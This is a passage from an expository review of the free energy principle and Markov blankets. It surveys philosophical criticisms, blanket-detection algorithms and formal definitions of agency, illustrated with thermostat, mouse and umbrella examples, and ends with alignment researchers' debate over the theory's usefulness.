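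The path version solves the problem of memory, since what a person remembers about the cup came through the senses at some earlier time. On this version, the boundary's whole history separates a thing from its surroundings, so its defenders give up the claim that the boundary's present state does. No part of the system needs to store that history. The path version also makes blankets easy to find, because any set of variables with the right couplings and independent noise will have one. Much therefore depends on which variables we choose.

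### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

That choice is central to the philosophical objection. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues start from the use of Markov blankets in statistics, where a blanket, which they call a Pearl blanket, is a property of variables in a model. In one of their examples of statistical inference, a person knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. The listener, not the melon, makes the inference by combining the sound with prior knowledge about melons.

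This example can also show how a blanket depends on the choice of variables. Suppose ripeness affects the firmness of the melon's flesh, which affects the sound. In a model with all three variables, firmness is a blanket between ripeness and sound. If we leave firmness out, the model links ripeness directly to sound and has no blanket between them, even though the melon has not changed.

Their next premise is that much of the literature on the free energy principle treats blankets as real boundaries, which they call Friston blankets. Researchers have used them to argue about where minds and organisms end, and to support the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth as a self-regulating system. But the mathematics establishes only that certain variables are conditionally independent. To conclude that an organism ends at a particular place, we also need a reason to think that these variables,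 rather than others, mark its boundary.

Supporters can therefore either keep to Pearl blankets, which are well understood but settle no questions about the boundaries of minds, or add metaphysical premises. In the second case, their conclusions depend mostly on those premises and do not follow from the mathematics alone.

Bruineberg and colleagues recommend separating two research programmes. In "inference with a model", scientists use blankets as a tool, or ask what model of the world an animal's brain uses. In "inference within a model", researchers hold that the physical system is itself a model of its environment, bounded by a literal blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues think the second programme may be interesting but is closer to metaphysics than to empirical science.

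Raja and colleagues make a related complaint about what they call the "Markov blanket trick". As *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* summarises it, researchers can impose a blanket on a system after the fact and then redescribe any behaviour as inference, which makes the theory hard to falsify. The results on sparse coupling partly answer this by showing that a proposed blanket can fail. Someone who names the variables in advance and measures the dependence between inside and outside risks being wrong. The complaint still applies to someone who keeps changing the variables until a blanket appears.

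### Are the map and the territory separate?

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the free-energy principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that one should not treat a modelling tool as a discovery about reality, but they object to a sharp division between the two and propose a continuum. This suits the study of weak blankets, where independence comes in degrees. A cell membrane is also more than a convenience of the modeller, because we can puncture it and see what happens. But that evidence comes from studying membranes, and we cannot judge how real the boundary between two variables is from their degree of independence alone.

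Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reject the charge more directly in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*. The alleged fallacy is to confuse a scientific model (the map) with what it describes (the territory). They reply that the free energy principle is a model of systems that themselves model their surroundings, so attributing a model to such a system is not a confusion.

This shows that the theory is coherent, because a theory of map-makers can attribute maps to them without error. But it does not show that every system the theory applies to is a map-maker. A footprint makes no maps, yet its depth would also count as a belief about the walker's weight.

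In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and his co-authors responded to the commentaries. They organised the response around whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using them commits one to, and what they can explain. They ended by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the criticisms to the earlier focus on static blankets. It proposes dynamic blankets, which can move and exchange matter with their surroundings, so flames and organisms are no longer counterexamples. This answers the objection that real boundaries shift, but not the objection from Bruineberg and colleagues, because someone still has to choose the variables and decide what kind of boundary to look for.

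### What the "as if" reading costs

Friston's position in the 2020 reply is more modest than the one Bruineberg and colleagues attack. He and his colleagues write of flows that look "as if" they are performing inference. On this reading, the principle offers a way of describing systems without making any claim about what goes on inside them. Physicists similarly find the correct path of a ray of light by describing it as if it chose the quickest route between two points, without concluding that light compares routes.

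The "as if" reading avoids the charge of confusing map and territory, but it weakens any claim that something is an agent. If a system qualifies simply by having the right statistics, the description does not distinguish agents from non-agents. Defining an agent as anything we can usefully describe as inferring and choosing makes agency depend on who is describing the system and what they want to know. Two people could then disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent even if they agreed on everything about how it works.

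To support the stronger claim that a system is an agent, we would need evidence about how it works. For example, we might find a part of an animal's brain that tracks the location of food, change the activity there, and see whether the animal searches in the wrong place. If it did, that would be evidence that the animal uses the information to guide its behaviour. A Markov blanket might help us decide where to look, but the evidence of agency would come from the experiment.

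*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, takes a similar view. It uses Markov blankets and active inference but treats them as redescriptions of how events in a system depend on one another over time, not as the foundation of agency. It bases agency on organisational closure (roughly, that a system's processes produce and maintain one another), together with measurement and control. It explicitly rejects the claim that any system with a Markov blanket is alive, autonomous or an agent.

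## What the account offers formal research on agency

A formal theory of agency should find the agent within a larger system, identify what it believes and wants, distinguish agents from everything else, and predict what an agent would do if circumstances changed. Friston's account bears on each of these tasks, but other researchers have written definitions that address some of them more directly.

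### Finding the agent

Most work on the free energy principle assumes that someone has already located the blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, describes an algorithm that searches for it in measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse. At every moment the algorithm labels each element as object, boundary or environment.

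Each label corresponds to one of three small groups of variables in a simpler underlying model. The object and environment variables can influence each other only through the boundary variables, and an element's label determines which group drives it. Labels can change, but an element cannot switch between object and environment without first becoming boundary. A molecule that a cell absorbs, for instance, would be labeled environment, then boundary, then object.

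The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the variables, adjusting the model as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which is variational free energy with the sign reversed. This free energy measures how well the researchers' model fits the system, and the object need not minimise anything.

Beck and Ramstead also needed a principle from outside the theory to choose among the many Markov blankets in a system. Even a single element at a single moment has a blanket, so a blanket shows only that we *can* divide the system at that point. They prefer labels that give the simplest description of the whole system, and they do not claim that the resulting objects have any metaphysical significance.

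| Test system | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, commonest result | swinging balls | balls in the instant of collision | balls nearly at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second result | swinging balls on one side | balls nearly at rest | swinging balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | the flame | front and back of the flame | burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz system | a point near one of two loops | the crossing between the loops | the point near the other loop |

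Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. An older method with fixed labels always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new method gives two results, though both are closer to what people see. The fuse is the most convincing case, because the object label moved with the flame and disappeared when the flame went out. The Lorenz system has only one moving point, so "object" and "environment" are two phases of its motion, and the object has no inside or outside in the ordinary sense.

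The fourth test was a simulated cell, made of particles that attract and repel each other until they form a nucleus and a membrane. The membrane later grows rotating structures like flagella. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered cloud, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. Of the four tests, this one came closest to modeling an organism, but the model cell does not pursue a goal, so none of the tests shows that the method can pick out an agent. Beck and Ramstead also warn against using this version for prediction, partly because it assumes linear dynamics and treats everything else as noise.

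In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) take a system already divided into two parts, X and Y, and ask how each affects the other. They group two histories of X together if both lead to the same predictions about Y's next step, whatever Y's own history. The group that X's history falls into captures everything in X's past that makes a difference to Y, and it serves as the active variable. Grouping Y's histories in the same way, by the predictions they give about X, yields the sensory variable. If X is a typist and Y a computer, all the thoughts that end in the same keystroke fall into one group, provided that the computer responds only to the keystroke.

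Rosas and colleagues prove that every two-part process has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling. The proof does not require a steady state, and it allows the parts to keep memories that cannot be read from their present boundary. But because every division has a causal blanket, finding one is not evidence that we divided the system in a sensible place.

Rosas and colleagues therefore measure the remainder that the blanket leaves out, which is the information that the next steps of X and Y share once we know both histories. Suppose that X and Y both copy the same fresh coin toss at every step. Neither history helps to predict the next toss, so the causal blanket is empty, but X and Y always match, so the remainder is one bit per step. A large remainder suggests that perception and action describe the system poorly. The measure could help to rank candidate divisions, but a low remainder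 does not make something an agent, since two rocks that never interact have a remainder of zero. They also leave the connection with inference to later work.

### Beliefs and wants

Once we have found a candidate, we could try to work out its beliefs from its behaviour. This is difficult because of the complete class theorem, a result from statistics. As *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* uses the theorem, for any behaviour and any preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal.

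Suppose someone rates carrying an umbrella as 1 unit of bother and getting wet as 10. Carrying the umbrella is optimal if they put the chance of rain above 10%, and leaving it at home is optimal if they put it lower, so we can find a belief that makes either choice optimal. If we don't know their preferences either, their belief is even harder to infer, because someone who minds getting wet twice as much will carry the umbrella once they put the chance of rain above 5%.

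In its original form, the theorem is narrower than Friston and colleagues' wording, because it covers only behaviour that no alternative beats in every circumstance. Someone who carries an umbrella and never opens it incurs a loss of 1 and still gets wet when it rains, so with these losses no belief about the weather makes the behaviour optimal. But an observer who may also adjust the preferences can treat it as optimal by supposing that the person likes carrying umbrellas.

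Optimal-looking behaviour is weak evidence that a system has the beliefs we attribute to it, because we can almost always find some that fit. The evidence would be stronger if we fitted the beliefs and preferences to some of the behaviour and then used them to predict the rest. Friston and colleagues go further and say that whether such a description fits the internal dynamics "cannot be answered", because a particle's internal states are private. Yet they also mention that neuroscientists breach the brain's blanket with invasive recordings, so the question is hard to answer but not impossible in principle.

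Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, look at how a system's states change rather than how well it performs. An interpretation assigns each state a belief about something hidden, and includes a model of how the hidden thing produces the system's inputs. It is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

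One of their examples is a machine that counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin. A reasoner that starts with all biases equally likely would give heads a probability of 2/3 after three heads and one tail, and 5/7 after another head. Another of their machines stores only the difference between the two counts. We can't interpret this one as estimating an unknown bias, because one head and one tail return it to its starting state, whereas a reasoner estimating the bias would have begun to favour a fair coin. But we can consistently interpret it as deciding which of two particular coins is being tossed. If one lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three, each head doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them. Starting from even odds, three heads and one tail give odds of 4 to 1.

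So an interpretation can be wrong, which is an advantage over a theory that attributes beliefs to everything with a Markov blanket. But more than one interpretation can fit the same machine. The state of the machine that keeps both counts also determines the difference between them, so either interpretation fits it. Every machine also has a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to learn. Virgo and colleagues accept that a machine's dynamics alone don't determine which interpretation is correct.

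Their definition depends only on the machine, not its surroundings, so a machine can reason consistently and still be mistaken about the world. In the exact version of Friston's theory, the belief comes from the actual statistics of the whole system and is correct by definition. This is a serious limitation in a theory of agency, because we explain much behaviour by false beliefs, as when someone waits for a bus that no longer runs.

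The 2021 paper leaves out action and goals, which Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They start from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Friston and colleagues connect their theory to this claim, but Conant and Ashby's proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex.

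In the new version, an observer chooses a "good set", the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a group that the system never leaves once inside. When the agent is in a given state, we interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the group.

A simple thermostat shows how this works. In this example, the room warms by one degree per step while the heater is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees or below, turns it off at 21 or above, and leaves it unchanged at 20. Success means staying between 19 and 21. The system then cycles through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. When the heater is on, we can interpret the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20,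 and when the heater is off, that it is at 20 or 21.

These beliefs change in a consistent way. If the thermostat is on and the next reading is 20, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, so its belief is again "19 or 20", which is true but less precise. The theorem permits this loss of information as forgetting. The temperatures the thermostat wants form a separate set, 19 to 21, and it regulates successfully because every temperature it believes possible is in that set.

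The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. But a doorstop has only one state, so its belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. They do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and without one we cannot use the theorem to decide which regulators are agents. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and it represents beliefs as lists of possibilities without probabilities, so Friston's mathematics is richer in both respects.

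Virgo and colleagues' work grew partly out of an attempt to remove the approximations and technical assumptions in Friston's monograph. They do not know whether their result is related to the free energy principle in any precise way. They state explicitly that an observer has to choose the agent's boundary, its goal and how it achieves that goal.

### Three verdicts on the thermostat

A thermostat whose voltage varies smoothly with the temperature is a strange particle, as we saw. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooler, which makes the room colder. The couplings haven't changed, so the thermostat is still a strange particle.

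The thermostat's beliefs, however, have changed, because they are conditional probabilities that depend on what the heater does. Rising temperature used to be a sign that the device was on, and now falling temperature is. So the thermostat has acquired a correct belief about the cooler without changing internally, even while it freezes the room. Virgo and colleagues' approach lets us keep the old interpretation and say that the thermostat wrongly believes it is controlling a heater.

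*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects. Under this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse that can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will start choosing left.

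Kenton and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram with two layers. The lower layer contains the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer contains the rules behind each of these, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses. To test whether the mouse's way of choosing depends on another rule, an experimenter changes that rule and gives the mouse time to learn. An algorithm then uses the diagram to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve.

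By this test the thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt if the heater starts to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), because the training process adapts to a new environment but the finished policy generally does not. They regard this as an insight into where simple systems get their goal-directedness. It also makes whether something counts as an agent depend on where we draw its boundary, which is the problem Markov blankets were supposed to solve.

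*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which optimises a function. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone. The paper illustrates the method with the movements of an object in a simple grid world.

We can apply the idea to the thermostat with invented numbers. In this example, it has ten possible readings, and we have seen it switch the heater on at the lower five and off at the upper five. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign "on" or "off" to ten readings. If all are equally likely for a device, this pattern has a probability of 1/1,024. If an agent is equally likely to have any of ten target temperatures, each producing a different pattern, the observed pattern has a probability of 1/10. If we considered both descriptions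 equally likely at the start, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is now about 99%.

But we might have assumed from the start that such devices have a single switching point, in one of ten places. Then both descriptions give the pattern a probability of 1/10, and we are back at 50%. The verdict depends on which devices and goals we considered plausible beforehand. This fits the subtitle of Orseau and colleagues' paper, which describes their definition as relative.

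Kenton and colleagues object that such a method considers only what a system does, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. They add that the method is of little use when a system has few possible behaviours, because a very short description cannot be shortened much. Their own definition avoids both problems, but it requires experiments, or at least a reliable prediction of their results.

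Friston's account can supply some of the same predictions. If we know all the equations of motion, we can replace the heater's equation and calculate what the thermostat would do, but the free energy description adds nothing to that calculation. The statistics of a blanket are even less informative. Beck and Ramstead treat two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike over time, and they note that this holds only relative to an environment. A second thermostat might reverse its rule if the room keeps cooling while the heater is on. As long as the heater works, the two thermostats behave identically and count as one type, but only the second would adapt to the cooler and so pass Kenton and colleagues' test.

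### Is it useful to think this way?

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about whether the theory helps them. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that part of the human brain predicts its sensory inputs and learns from its errors, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. Byrnes calls it an "unfalsifiable tautology", which is not damning in itself, because the same is true of any mathematical theorem, including ones physicists constantly need, such as Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from symmetries. But Byrnes has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

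In the language of active inference, a thermostat predicts that the room will stay at a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what would happen if two thermostats controlled one heater, so that it ran only when both called for heat, or when either did. If we think of the thermostats as switches, the answer is easy to work out. With settings of 19 and 21 degrees, the heater comes on below 19 in the first case and below 21 in the second. It is much less obvious how to derive this from what the pair of thermostats predicts.

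Byrnes also argues that calling this a prediction hides an important difference. A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one, and a thermostat does not. Perception and action also differ in what the brain can learn from failure. It finds out what it should have predicted after a failed prediction, but not which action would have worked after a failed action. Byrnes concludes that perception and action need different learning algorithms, even if one equation covers both.

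In December 2024 Byrnes added that we can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. This is the most damaging point for a theory of agency, as the 2022 definitions illustrate. They define the cost of a sensation as its surprisal. If a patient is in pain on nine days out of ten, a day with pain has a surprisal of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and a day without it has a surprisal of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Under these definitions, the patient prefers pain. People who build active inference models avoid this by specifying the agent's preferences in a separate distribution, but those preferences then come from the modeller and not from the particle's statistics. Virgo and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because it treats what the agent believes and what it wants as separate sets from the start.

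Roman Leventov defended the theory for its generality in a March 2023 reply to Byrnes. Nobody knows how future AI systems will work, so a vocabulary for goals and beliefs that does not depend on their design could be valuable. Control theory suits an engineered thermostat, but Leventov considers it incomplete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. Leventov also points out that reinforcement learning is a limiting case of active inference, but not vice versa.

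This answers the complaint that the theory is too general to be worth having, but it doesn't answer the thermostat quiz. A general vocabulary helps if it leads to conclusions about particular systems that we would otherwise have missed. Leventov's best candidate is an experiment in which neurons in a dish appeared to learn the video game Pong, but Leventov admits that reinforcement learning might describe it equally well.

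Leventov was not convinced that Friston and colleagues derive an agent's preferences from the free energy principle. The path version of the principle concerns beliefs about what is happening over the same stretch of time as the internal path, but an agent also needs preferences about the future. Leventov found it most coherent to treat active inference as a theory of agency *inspired by* the free energy principle, with preferences as an extra assumption.

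Even so, Leventov called active inference "doomed" as a fully general theory, because it assumes all of an agent's beliefs fit into one probability distribution, which may not be true. Suppose someone considers three statements two at a time, and always gives the first and second the same answer, the second and third the same answer, but the first and third opposite answers. Each pair of answers is consistent by itself, but no single distribution over all three statements can produce them all. Leventov expects real minds to have beliefs like this, and compares active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is not the final theory.
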